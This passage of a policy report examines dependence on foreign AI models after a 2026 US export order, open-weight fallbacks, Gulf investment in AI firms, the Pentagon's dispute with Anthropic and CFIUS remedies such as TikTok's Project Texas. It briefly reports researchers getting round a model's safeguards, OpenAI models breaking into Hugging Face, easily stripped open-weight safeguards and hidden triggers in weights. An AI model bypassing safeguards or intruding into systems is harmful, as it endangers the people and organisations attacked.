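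Reiners thinks the European fears are exaggerated. He sees the order as a hasty response to a security scare, made with the only tool officials had. He argues that if the White House wanted to bully its allies, it could do so without crippling America's most profitable companies. The evidence supports him on motive, since the order hit American customers as hard as foreign ones and nobody in Washington is known to have asked any ally for anything in return for lifting it.

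A ministry that loses access to its model on a Friday night is just as badly off if Washington meant no harm. An interruption without warning or stated reasons is also harder to plan for than a threat, because a threatened government at least knows what the other side wants. Some of what happened could also be used as pressure later. The 26 June letter showed that officials could restore access to chosen users while others waited, and the first users they chose were all American.

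### The argument that dependence threatens security

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey published the fullest analysis of the episode in August 2026. They argue that frontier models are becoming part of a country's cyber defences. In British government tests, the best public models improved over 18 months from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. Defenders will need comparable models to keep up. The June order showed that a foreign government can withdraw those models within hours, while attackers keep theirs by misusing ordinary commercial accounts or running models they have already downloaded. A country could therefore lose its best defensive tools and still face attackers using models that are nearly as good.

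They point out that the United States and China hold about 90 per cent of frontier computing power, and that all 50 top-ranked models in an April 2026 index by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, are American or Chinese.

These figures are a better measure of how concentrated supply is than of how fast a customer could switch. The 50 models come from many competing companies, and in June a customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 or a rival's model the same evening. The two producing countries are also rivals, so they are unlikely to cut off the same customer together. Dependence looks worst for a country that has ruled out Chinese models on security grounds, because one government then has power over nearly all its remaining choices.

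The AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore expect that a poor country would get more protection from fixing those weaknesses than from training a model, though they admit they are generalising from a single case.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls are futile because they cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that controls that eventually fail can still lock a country out for months, which matters when the models improve this quickly.

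### Access guarantees

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to negotiate for access to AI models as they do for energy. They want published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and a remedy if the supplier breaks its commitments. A guarantee requires little of the supplier, and the exemptions of 26 June show that officials can write one quickly.

A guarantee probably would not have helped on 12 June. Washington would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, which was the reason it gave for the order. An exemption for allies would also have worked only if Anthropic could tell a Dutch user from a Russian one, which it said it could not reliably do. A government that wants a guarantee should therefore also ask for a way to verify its users, at least for hospitals, power companies and its own departments.

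Satellite navigation is a discouraging precedent. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. But Europe has things the United States needs, including the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML, and mutual need makes a promise more reliable. Viola does not seem to have used that leverage, since the EU joined the supply-chain agreement anyway.

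### Local hosting

Hosting a foreign company's model in a domestic data centre would not have kept it running either. The order applied to foreign users wherever they were, so Anthropic would have had to switch off a copy in Frankfurt just as it did one in Virginia. Local hosting does help in other ways, such as keeping sensitive data under domestic law.

It also tends to move the dependence instead of ending it. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in the same think tank's index had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A national data centre usually still needs American chips, and often American software to manage them. Local hosting protects against an order like June's only if the country also holds a model that no foreign supplier can turn off.

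### Open-weight models as a fallback

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Once a ministry has a copy and the machines to run it, neither the developer nor the developer's government can switch it off. The best of these models are Chinese, so judging a country's dependence means estimating how much it would lose by falling back on them.

The best evidence comes from July 2026 tests of how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 can hack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

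| Test | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Score for developing exploits | 32% | 24% for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model |
| Tasks in which the model gained full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average for the strongest models |
| Average progress in a 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 for the strongest American models |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind on the hardest tasks. It completed the network attack once, but this is weaker evidence of its ability than it seems, because the network had no active defenders and the testers gave the model a way in at the start.

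The gap may be smaller for an ordinary customer than the table suggests. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but paying customers get versions that refuse some requests. The senators wrote that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones would not do enough of the work. The tests also covered only hacking, an ability that a tax office does not need for summarising letters.

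AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. They were also cheaper, with one long simulated attack costing about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's. AISI warned that the open models might not keep pace with the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

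Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under its own licence, TechInformed reported, and recommends running them on at least 64 AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion. At the same price per chip, 64 chips would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million, and at that cluster's rate of power use they would need roughly 83 to 115 kilowatts. A single government department could afford that for its most important work, but a national service would need many such installations.

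A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, says no country can suddenly ban the use of open-source AI. That is true of copies people already have, but governments can still restrict the next version or the companies that host it. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might limit access to Chinese open-weight models, 179 technology founders and companies protested, followed by a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. Compliance Week argues that Beijing could stop weights from leaving China with only small additions to its existing rules. An open-weight model kept as a fallback would still work without updates, but it would fall several months further behind with each new generation of closed models.

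Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and practise switching over, rather than rely on a hosting company. The country would also need to test what it downloads, because the safeguards on open weights are easy to remove and a hidden flaw in a Chinese model would be in every copy.

### Pooled regional capacity

Countries that cannot afford enough chips alone could share them. The EU aims to raise €200 billion for AI and to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Five would hold about 500,000 chips, fewer than the roughly 550,000 at xAI's Colossus 2. Europe would have to import all the chips for its gigafactories, and its industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry.

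So pooling is unlikely to produce a European rival to the strongest American models, particularly as the hardware and energy cost of a frontier training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. It could still be worth the money. About every eight months, better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so a shared facility could train a respectable model somewhat later. It could also run open-weight models for many countries at once. Few countries of Britain's size will match a frontier training cluster on their own, since one draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which uses about 5 megawatts.

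The members would have to agree in advance on who gets to use the shared machines first in an emergency. If American models became unavailable during a wave of cyberattacks, every member would want those machines at the same time.

Of the four remedies, keeping a copy of open weights and the machines to run them gives the most reliable protection against another sudden order, and smaller countries can afford this by pooling resources. Guarantees are worth seeking because they cost little, but a government should not make a hospital system depend on one.

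### The home government and the shareholders

Foreign shareholders played no known part in the June shutdown. Anthropic was an American company with American managers, and its own government interrupted the service. MGX had already invested in the company twice, yet users in the UAE lost the models on the same evening as everyone else. A state fund may buy shares in the hope of securing its country's access to AI, but the shares do not protect that access from a shutdown like this one.

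Amazon is a large shareholder with no vote on ordinary matters, and its influence in this case did not come from its shares. Its researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials took Amazon's report seriously because the company is a large cloud provider that governments often consult about security.

The American government also has much more power over Anthropic than any foreign investor has. A fund that refused to join a funding round might cost the owners a few billion dollars. In one evening, the Commerce Department took away a product that had, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of users. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that this power posed a risk to the company's plans to list its shares.

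Forcing Qatar or the UAE to sell their stakes to American investors would not have changed the June order, and it would not make foreign customers' access safer in future, because the same government could still give the same order. A government that buys AI from abroad should therefore check which state can order its supplier to stop before it checks who owns the supplier's shares, and it should do this for DeepSeek as well as Anthropic.

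## Arguments for and against restricting foreign capital

Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee and some national-security analysts want tighter limits on foreign money in American technology. The Trump administration opposes such limits because it wants investment from allied countries, the AI companies because they want the money, and some security specialists because they would rather regulate what a company does than who owns it. Hardly anyone in Washington would let a Chinese state fund buy into a frontier AI company, so the dispute is mostly about small stakes held by funds from friendly states.

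### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic has taken both sides on restricting foreign capital. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought a stake in the company for $500 million, and FTX's bankruptcy estate put the stake up for sale in early 2024, when it was worth more than $1 billion. Anthropic's founders did not run the sale, but they had the right to reject buyers. The company ruled out Saudi money because of national-security concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*.

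The exclusion covered Saudi Arabia, not the Gulf states in general. Court filings that March showed that the largest buyer, which agreed to pay about $500 million, was a company owned by Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi state fund that co-founded MGX. A Gulf state therefore had an indirect stake in Anthropic well before Anthropic itself began asking Gulf funds for money.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reported that in July 2025 he told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, even though this would "enrich dictators". He wrote that the Middle East had "$100B or more" to invest, and that without this money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier.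 He did not think a business could run on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success".

Amodei wanted to limit the investors to a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", according to The American Bazaar. But in parts of the message that WIRED published, he conceded that the hope of more money in later rounds could give Gulf investors some soft power over the company. He proposed to accept only money that came without concessions. He also thought it consistent to want a rule against such investment for every company and to accept the money once rivals were taking it.

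Qatar's fund invested two months later, and MGX followed in February 2026. The message is unusually good evidence for restricting foreign capital, because Amodei was telling his own staff about a danger while arguing for the investment that would create it. It shows that he expected pressure, but it is not evidence that investors applied any.

### Do state funds act for their governments?

Elly Rostoum of CEPA argues that sovereign funds invest partly for non-commercial reasons and want a long-term position in technologies that will decide future economic power. She counts $10.5 trillion in foreign investment pledges to the United States since 2025, about half of it from governments. The UAE promised $1.4 trillion and Qatar $1.2 trillion.

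Qatar's pledge is about twice what its sovereign fund manages. Rostoum accepts that some of the promised money may never arrive, so the totals are a poor measure of how much of American technology foreign states will own. But they support her main point, because a government that promises more than its fund holds is conducting diplomacy and may expect something besides a financial return.

Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* makes a more serious accusation, based on Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. A company tied to him agreed to pay half a billion dollars for the stake four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. At least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities up front. The Democrats list ten later decisions that helped the UAE, including the fast-track programme for frequent investors, which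 the UAE had lobbied for.

This is a partisan staff report, and the order of events does not prove a bargain. Some of the decisions also had wider causes, such as when the administration scrapped the previous government's limits on chip exports for every country. But if the accusation is right, the UAE bought its influence through a stake in the President's family business, which a ban on Gulf shareholdings in AI companies would not have prevented.

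Research on companies that sovereign funds invest in modestly supports restrictions. In a 2015 study of listed companies, Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson found that share prices rose less when a sovereign fund bought in than when a private investor did. The companies' profitability and sales growth were also weaker over the next three years. These results don't measure whether secrets leaked, and although political interference would explain them, so would a tendency among the funds to choose worse companies.

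### What an investor can learn

Some investors get more than financial reports, although opponents of restrictions often say that a small shareholder gets nothing else. Sam Altman said under oath in 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that some investors had continuing access to the company's confidential information and would lose it if they made non-passive investments in competitors.

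Commercial partners get more access to an AI company's information than purely financial investors do. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, reported that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others could not get. The access came with joint work on chips and data centres, which financial investors do not do.

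Rostoum points out that the law may bar a company from sharing controlled technology with a foreign investor even when the investment itself is legal. In her words, "capital may cross borders, but not knowledge". But this restriction may not cover other information that a foreign government could find valuable, such as a company's plans for its next model, its expected spending on chips and the names of its largest customers. One potential investor in SpaceX was promised site visits and executive interviews, which would have provided this kind of information.

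Some investors in AI companies receive confidential information, but no public document shows whether MGX or Qatar's fund does. Supporters of restrictions cannot assume that they do, and the companies could settle the question by showing a reviewer their agreements with these investors.

### One fund with shares in several rivals

MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If it received briefings from all three, it could compare their costs, training plans and safety problems, which none of the companies could do. Its chairman also chairs G42, which develops its own AI models and buys American chips, so he would have a direct use for the comparison.

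OpenAI's rule would not necessarily prevent this. As Altman described it, an investor loses access to OpenAI's information after making a non-passive investment in a competitor, so a fund with a passive holding in Anthropic could apparently keep receiving it.

Economists have a different worry about common ownership, that companies with the same shareholders may compete less hard. A much-cited 2018 study by Azar, Schmalz and Tecu estimated that common ownership had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 per cent. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone re-examined the airline data in 2022 and found no such effect. Even if the first study was right, it concerned large institutions that owned substantial parts of several airlines. MGX owns perhaps one or two per cent of Anthropic and has no evident way to make it compete less hard with OpenAI.

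American shareholders have the same conflicts of interest, sometimes more severe ones. Amazon had put about $8 billion into Anthropic by June 2026 and committed up to $25 billion more (Roytburg 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). It also owns part of the competition and sells rival models through its cloud service. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 that led to the export order in June. Some analysts suspected a commercial motive, and one told Roytburg that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". But the findings may have alarmed Amazon, and some reports suggest that it told Anthropic before it told the White House.

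Whatever Amazon's motive, its report did Anthropic more visible damage than anything a foreign fund has done. Barring investors from receiving confidential briefings from two competing developers would address the problem better than a nationality test, which would not affect Amazon.

### Could a partner pass technology to China?

The Senate Democrats rely heavily on G42's history. They cite reports that American intelligence officials caught the company providing US technology that helped China improve its missiles. They also say that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm after promising to sell them. One of their sources is a 2024 Bloomberg article about Lunate, another Abu Dhabi firm, taking over G42's China fund. Such a transfer may satisfy the wording of the promise without ending Abu Dhabi's stake in the Chinese companies.

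The missile claim would be serious if true, but outsiders cannot check it because the intelligence remains secret. Nothing in the account suggests that G42 obtained the technology by owning shares in the company that made it, and companies usually get advanced technology by buying it.

The American chip designer Cerebras is a better test because G42 both invested in it and bought from it. G42 accounted for 87 per cent of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024. CFIUS cleared G42's investment in March 2025, which the Democrats regard as one of the ten favours. If CFIUS had blocked the investment, G42 could still have bought Cerebras's computers, subject to export rules, and its orders would have given it far more influence over the company than a minority holding. The danger of leakage to China is therefore a good reason to control exports and inspect data centres, but a weak reason to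 stop a fund from holding passive shares.

### What refusing the money would cost

The simplest argument against restrictions, made in Amodei's message, is that a company without Gulf money falls behind one that has it. MGX probably invested between $6 billion and $27 billion in Anthropic before the November listing. At Anthropic's June spending rate of at least $1.25 billion a month, that would have paid for at most five to 22 months of compute.

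Those months are an upper limit on the loss, because other investors would have replaced some of the money. Rostoum thinks the United States is rich enough to do without it and that accepting it reflects "less financial necessity than political choice". Anthropic's record listing in November supports her view for companies large enough to go public. It is weaker evidence about July 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller and Amodei had to decide.

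When one company refuses foreign capital, its rivals can take it. Anthropic excluded Saudi buyers, which may have spared it an ethical compromise but did not keep Saudi money out of American AI. The Saudi-backed company HUMAIN later put $3 billion into xAI, and Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Has Discussed Raising Money From Saudi Arabia, Indian Investors* that OpenAI has talked to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund about investing.

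A law covering every American developer would solve that problem, but the funds could then invest in France or China instead. American companies would still lead in models and chips, and the funds want a stake in that lead. Gulf investors would therefore probably accept stricter conditions before going elsewhere, but a complete ban would not give them that option.

Restrictions would also help the largest technology companies. Google and Amazon can pay for AI from the profits of their other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on selling shares. Google and Amazon together already own 28 per cent of Anthropic. If foreign funds could not invest, the independent developers would have to raise more money from rivals like these, which might leave fewer independent competitors. This seems a better argument against a broad ban than the fear of slower growth.

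There is little evidence on whether restricting foreign capital would provoke retaliation. In 2006 opposition in Congress led Dubai's state-owned ports company to give up terminals at six American ports, even though CFIUS had cleared the deal. The UAE was offended but continued to host American warships. Today it also depends on Washington for chips, which gives it another reason not to retaliate. China is more likely to retaliate, but the United States already restricts Chinese investment, and a rule aimed at Gulf funds would give Beijing little new reason to do so.

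### The Pentagon's case against an American company

Domestic ownership does not necessarily resolve security concerns. In February 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets officials exclude a supplier from defence contracts. It did so even though American founders control the company and the Pentagon's security agency, which also examines the foreign ownership of contractors, had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

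The dispute was over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic's contracts barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and in late 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He threatened either to designate it a risk or to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest. President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline.

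Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In the first case, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, and its lawyers had backed away from the main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and the only factor specific to Anthropic that they still relied on was a lack of "trust".

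Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agreed that invoking "national security" should not end a court's review, but thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

The federal appeals court in Washington then voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work.

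The judges disagreed over the word "manipulate" in the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that the definition required no bad motive and that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a supplier a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce contract restrictions that the department thinks unreasonable. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern.

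On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

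MGX had joined an Anthropic funding round in the same month as the designation, but by August the remaining factor was distrust of Anthropic's American managers. Replacing every foreign shareholder with an American one would not have resolved that distrust. Domestic ownership does make a dispute easier for a government to handle. The Pentagon could cancel contracts and argue its case before American judges, whereas a supplier controlled from abroad might be under secret orders from another state.

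The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes from the Pentagon dispute and the June export order that the main contest is now over authority, especially over who decides whether a powerful model is safe to release. That fits both episodes but fits TikTok less well, because the government's complaint there was that the owner answered to Beijing.

### Rules on conduct

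Some security specialists would protect AI companies directly from theft, as Feldman and colleagues propose, instead of screening the companies' shareholders. Access logs, staff checks and limits on copying model weights work against spies regardless of who employs them. These measures would also have been more useful against Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets, than any ownership rule.

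Such rules are less effective against investors' influence. A developer that keeps quiet about an investor's misuse of its model may break no security rule, and its silence would not show up in an access log. Amodei described this kind of danger to his staff. Public disclosure of investors' side agreements would help, as would a ban on tying investment to a company's policy decisions.

Conduct rules can also be too broad. Under the appeals court's reading, the 2018 law applies regardless of nationality or motive, as advocates of conduct rules might wish, but it also covers a company that openly states its terms in a contract. A rule limited to specific acts, such as unauthorised copying or undisclosed changes to a model, would leave officials less room to punish a company they dislike.

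### What evidence can settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and somebody already has the documents or could collect them.

| Disputed fact | Who could settle it |
|---|---|
| Do state funds receive technical or strategic briefings? | The companies, by showing CFIUS their side agreements and a log of investor meetings |
| Does MGX share information between its holdings, or with G42? | MGX, by letting an auditor examine who receives each company's reports |
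| Would other investors replace the money? | The banks that ran the funding rounds, which know who asked for shares and at what price |
| Did G42's technology reach the Chinese military? | American intelligence agencies, by briefing Congress or publishing a summary |

People could agree on all four answers and still disagree about what to do. Replacing one state fund in the May round might have cost Anthropic's owners about $7 billion. Suppose that banning a state fund cost a company's owners that much, and that a serious leak would do $700 billion of harm. The ban would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of a leak by more than one percentage point. The reduction is probably much smaller than that for a passive fund that receives no briefings, but it could be larger for a fund with engineers inside the company.

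The sum gives a dollar lost by shareholders the same weight as a dollar of harm to the public, which not everyone would accept. It also counts slower growth only as a loss. People who think AI companies are already moving too fast might welcome a rule that made it harder for them to raise money, but anyone who fears that China will overtake those companies would see each month of delay as a danger in itself.

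Amodei's remark about enriching dictators raises an objection that security conditions cannot address. MGX has made about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares, and people who think it is wrong to enrich an authoritarian government will object to that gain even if the fund never obtains secrets or influence. In 2025, Anthropic called this a real downside but decided that the money outweighed it.

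## Choosing conditions short of a forced sale

A reviewer who finds a risk in a foreign stake or a foreign-owned service can choose from many remedies short of a forced sale. The table lists remedies roughly from lightest to heaviest. CFIUS can write several of these into a mitigation agreement, while others need a separate law or an order to government departments.

| Remedy | Risk it addresses | Who monitors it | How it fails |
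|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of owners | Hidden investors | Reviewing agency | Owners use nominees, or nobody acts on the names |
| Passive stake without information rights | Leaks and pressure from an investor | Company lawyers, with agency checks | Executives brief the investor informally |
| Security officer and audits | Improper access to data or weights | The officer and an outside firm | The company pays both, and logs can miss things |
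| Separate board of cleared citizens | Orders from a foreign parent | The agency that approves the directors | The business still needs the parent's code or money |
| Data kept in the country | Seizure or copying abroad | The company hosting the data | Staff abroad log in remotely, or exceptions multiply |
| Government veto share | Sale or relocation of the company | The government | It covers only listed decisions, and officials may misuse it |
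| Cap on foreign holdings | Gradual foreign control | The company and a regulator | A small holder can still have a strong contract |
| Exclusion from government use | Loss of official secrets | Each department's IT staff | Other products contain the banned model |
| Ban on the service | Mass collection of data | App stores and internet providers | Users get round the block |

### Conditions on the investor

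Disclosure imposes little burden, and the other remedies depend on it, but it does not restrain anyone by itself. With a list of SpaceX's Chinese investors, the Pentagon would have known whom to ask about, but those investors could still have received any briefings they had been promised.

The most useful condition for a state fund from a friendly country is usually a passive stake, in which the fund keeps its shares but gives up any board or observer seat, veto or private briefings. A reviewer can confirm most of this by reading the shareholders' agreement and every side letter. An executive may still tell the fund about the next model informally, without leaving a record. Requiring the company to log its meetings with the fund would at least make an unrecorded briefing a breach.

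Security officers and auditors suit cases where the investor keeps some contact with the company. The officer is an employee, usually approved by the government, who reports violations to the government. These arrangements need inspectors, and CFIUS roughly halved its site visits in 2025. A reviewer should therefore prefer a condition the parties can complete before closing, such as deleting a clause, to one that somebody must check every month.

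### Restrictions companies set themselves

A company can impose some of these limits voluntarily. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to customers anywhere in the world that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries it does not serve, including China. It had already barred customers in China, but Chinese groups could still buy access through subsidiaries in places like Singapore. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

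The rule applies to customers, not shareholders, and addresses the risk that a Chinese parent could use a foreign subsidiary to copy Claude's abilities or get its help with military work. Anthropic has to enforce the rule itself, and an ownership test catches only customers who are truthful about who they are. Anthropic later accused Moonshot of reaching Claude through fraudulent accounts.

A company can also drop its own rule when the rule becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its refusal of Gulf money. A reviewer relying on a voluntary restriction should ask the company to put it in a binding agreement.

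### The draft agreement with TikTok

TikTok's attempt to keep its Chinese owner is the most detailed public example of heavy conditions. On 23 August 2022 the company sent American officials what it called its final draft of a national security agreement. TikTok (2024) told the appeals court that the draft was 90 pages long. The company called its programme for carrying out the agreement Project Texas, after the home state of the cloud company Oracle.

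The draft put the sensitive parts of the American business into a new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security. David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, set out its main terms in a declaration that the U.S. government (2024) filed in court:

- Three directors with no ties to ByteDance would run the subsidiary, and the government would approve them, the senior managers and other new staff.
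- Oracle would store Americans' protected data in the United States, and the subsidiary would delete it within 18 months.
- Oracle and a separate inspector would examine the app's source code, including each update, before it ran in America.
- The government could fine the company, or order Oracle to suspend the service after certain violations. TikTok called this suspension power a "kill switch".

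A draft from that summer, obtained by Forbes, would also have let agencies inspect TikTok's American offices, records and servers with little or sometimes no notice, according to Firstpost. Officials could also have blocked changes to the app's terms of service.

According to *Project Texas* (Perault and Sacks, 2023), TikTok said at a briefing that it expected to spend $1.5 billion setting up the subsidiary and $700 million to $1 billion a year running it. With 170 million American users, the annual running cost is about $4 to $6 per user. A large advertising business can afford that, but a small AI company could not. TikTok also planned for six outside organisations to monitor the arrangement, including Oracle, a code inspector and an auditor to confirm that it had deleted old data.

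TikTok built much of Project Texas without a signed agreement. Perault (2024) reported in *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?* that by May 2024 the subsidiary had more than 2,000 employees, up from about 700 in January 2023, and that Oracle could cut off the app's data. But the subsidiary had no independent board because the government had not approved the nominees. Two of the six monitors were missing for similar reasons, and TikTok had not finished deleting American data from foreign servers. The account comes from a TikTok briefing, and the company helped fund the research centre Perault directed. It still shows that some of the strongest safeguards could not start until the government agreed to take part.

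### Why officials rejected it

In March 2023 officials told TikTok that the draft was not enough. Newman's most basic objection was that ByteDance would still receive some American data, write the software and have a say in running the business. Two of the five directors of TikTok's main American company would come from ByteDance, and the board could not meet without them. Data would still go to China for purposes such as engineering and business statistics, and an auditor monitoring the transfers could not tell a legitimate one from one made for Chinese intelligence.

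The best-known objection concerned the difficulty of reviewing TikTok's source code. ByteDance had told officials in 2022 that the code contained two billion lines, compared with about 50 million for Windows. Oracle estimated that reviewing it all would take three years even if the code stayed the same, but ByteDance updated it regularly.

TikTok's expert, who had designed code reviews for CFIUS, called the comparison misleading. The two billion lines covered the whole platform, including its servers, while the iPhone app had 18.6 million. The draft also committed Oracle to finishing a first review in 180 days. Reviewers would scan the code automatically, compare borrowed parts with the public originals and read selected sections themselves. After that, they would check only the changes in each update.

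Finishing in three years would mean reviewing about 1.8 million lines a day, and finishing in 180 days would mean about 11 million. Either way, software would have to do most of the reading. The underlying disagreement between the two sides was about how thorough a review has to be, and AI tools have made a thorough one much quicker since 2022. The three-year figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a review would take now, although Markey (2026), a Democratic senator, repeated it in a letter to TikTok's new American owners in May.

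Newman also argued that China could use TikTok's ordinary features without changing them, a risk that reading the code faster would not address. Staff could "heat" a video, or manually boost it so that more people saw it, and the same code would work for a football clip or propaganda. TikTok's expert replied that every heating campaign would have an identification number and leave records for Oracle to audit. Those records would identify who boosted a video but would not always show the reason.

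Another weakness Markey describes is that ByteDance could hide a harmful change in an urgent security fix. The American company would then have to either leave users exposed while it checked the fix or install it unchecked.

Officials also considered the kill switch weak. The government could use it only for a fixed list of violations, most of them obvious ones such as failing to pay Oracle, and not merely because intelligence agencies had become alarmed. ByteDance could have contested each step, and officials would have had to learn of a threat in time to act on it.

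All of this depended on trust. Newman wrote that an agreement needs some good faith because the government cannot watch a company every day, and ByteDance's tracking of journalists had destroyed what trust there was. TikTok's expert argued that the government could trust Oracle instead, and that the government had used independent boards in scores of cases where it had unfavourable intelligence about the foreign parent. That argument is fair for storage and access but weaker for software, because Oracle would have been checking code that ByteDance continued to write.

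The D.C. Circuit treated these disputes as matters of judgement and deferred to the government, so no court has decided whether Project Texas would have worked.

Newman also described conditions that do work. If a Chinese company invested in a business near a military base, CFIUS could keep Chinese citizens off the site, put a guard at the gate and have an outsider check the logbook against the camera footage. An outsider can tell whether the company is obeying these rules.

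That test favours conditions on a minority investor in AI. A reviewer can check whether a state fund has an observer seat or whether its engineers have accounts on the company's systems. A Chinese-owned chatbot would be harder to make safe than TikTok because its behaviour depends on model weights, which nobody can read like source code. Testers could easily miss a response that appears only after a rare phrase.

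### Veto shares and ownership caps

A golden share lets a government block certain decisions without owning much of the company. The United States took one in June 2025 when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel. It lets the President veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. China has a similar arrangement with a ByteDance subsidiary, in which it holds a 1 per cent stake and a board seat.

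A veto share in a frontier AI company could let the government block a sale of the business, the transfer of weights to another country or an agreement giving a foreign state information rights. It would suit an unlisted developer whose founders might sell, but it would do little about a fund that owns a few per cent of the company. An official who disliked the company's policies might also use the veto to extract unrelated concessions, which an AI company would have reason to fear after the Pentagon's attempt to punish Anthropic.

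American law has long capped foreign ownership in some industries. It limits foreign holdings in broadcasters, and it requires that citizens actually control airlines and that foreigners hold at most a quarter of the votes. Some listed airlines keep a separate register of foreign-held shares and suspend votes above the limit, so a cap is possible even for a listed company. But a cap of 10 per cent on any one investor would have restricted SoftBank, a private investor from an allied country, but not MGX, the state fund that worries people more.

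### Proposals for the US government to own shares

In 2026 several American politicians and companies proposed that the US government own part of the AI industry. OpenAI discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares and suggested that other developers do the same, according to CTV News. The shares would go into a fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on large AI companies, payable in voting shares, that would also give the government seats on their boards.

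A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion at the company's last private valuation. The 30 corporate investments that the government had announced since early 2025 were worth less in total, at $26.7 billion, according to Patterson and Mallaby's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

Supporters of a public stake in AI companies mostly want to share the profits with the public. A passive stake would be a weak defence against foreign influence. If OpenAI issued new shares to create one, a foreign fund's 4 per cent holding would shrink to 3.8 per cent, but the fund would keep its seat and its briefings. Sanders's version would give the government control, but the government would then be running the companies it is supposed to regulate.

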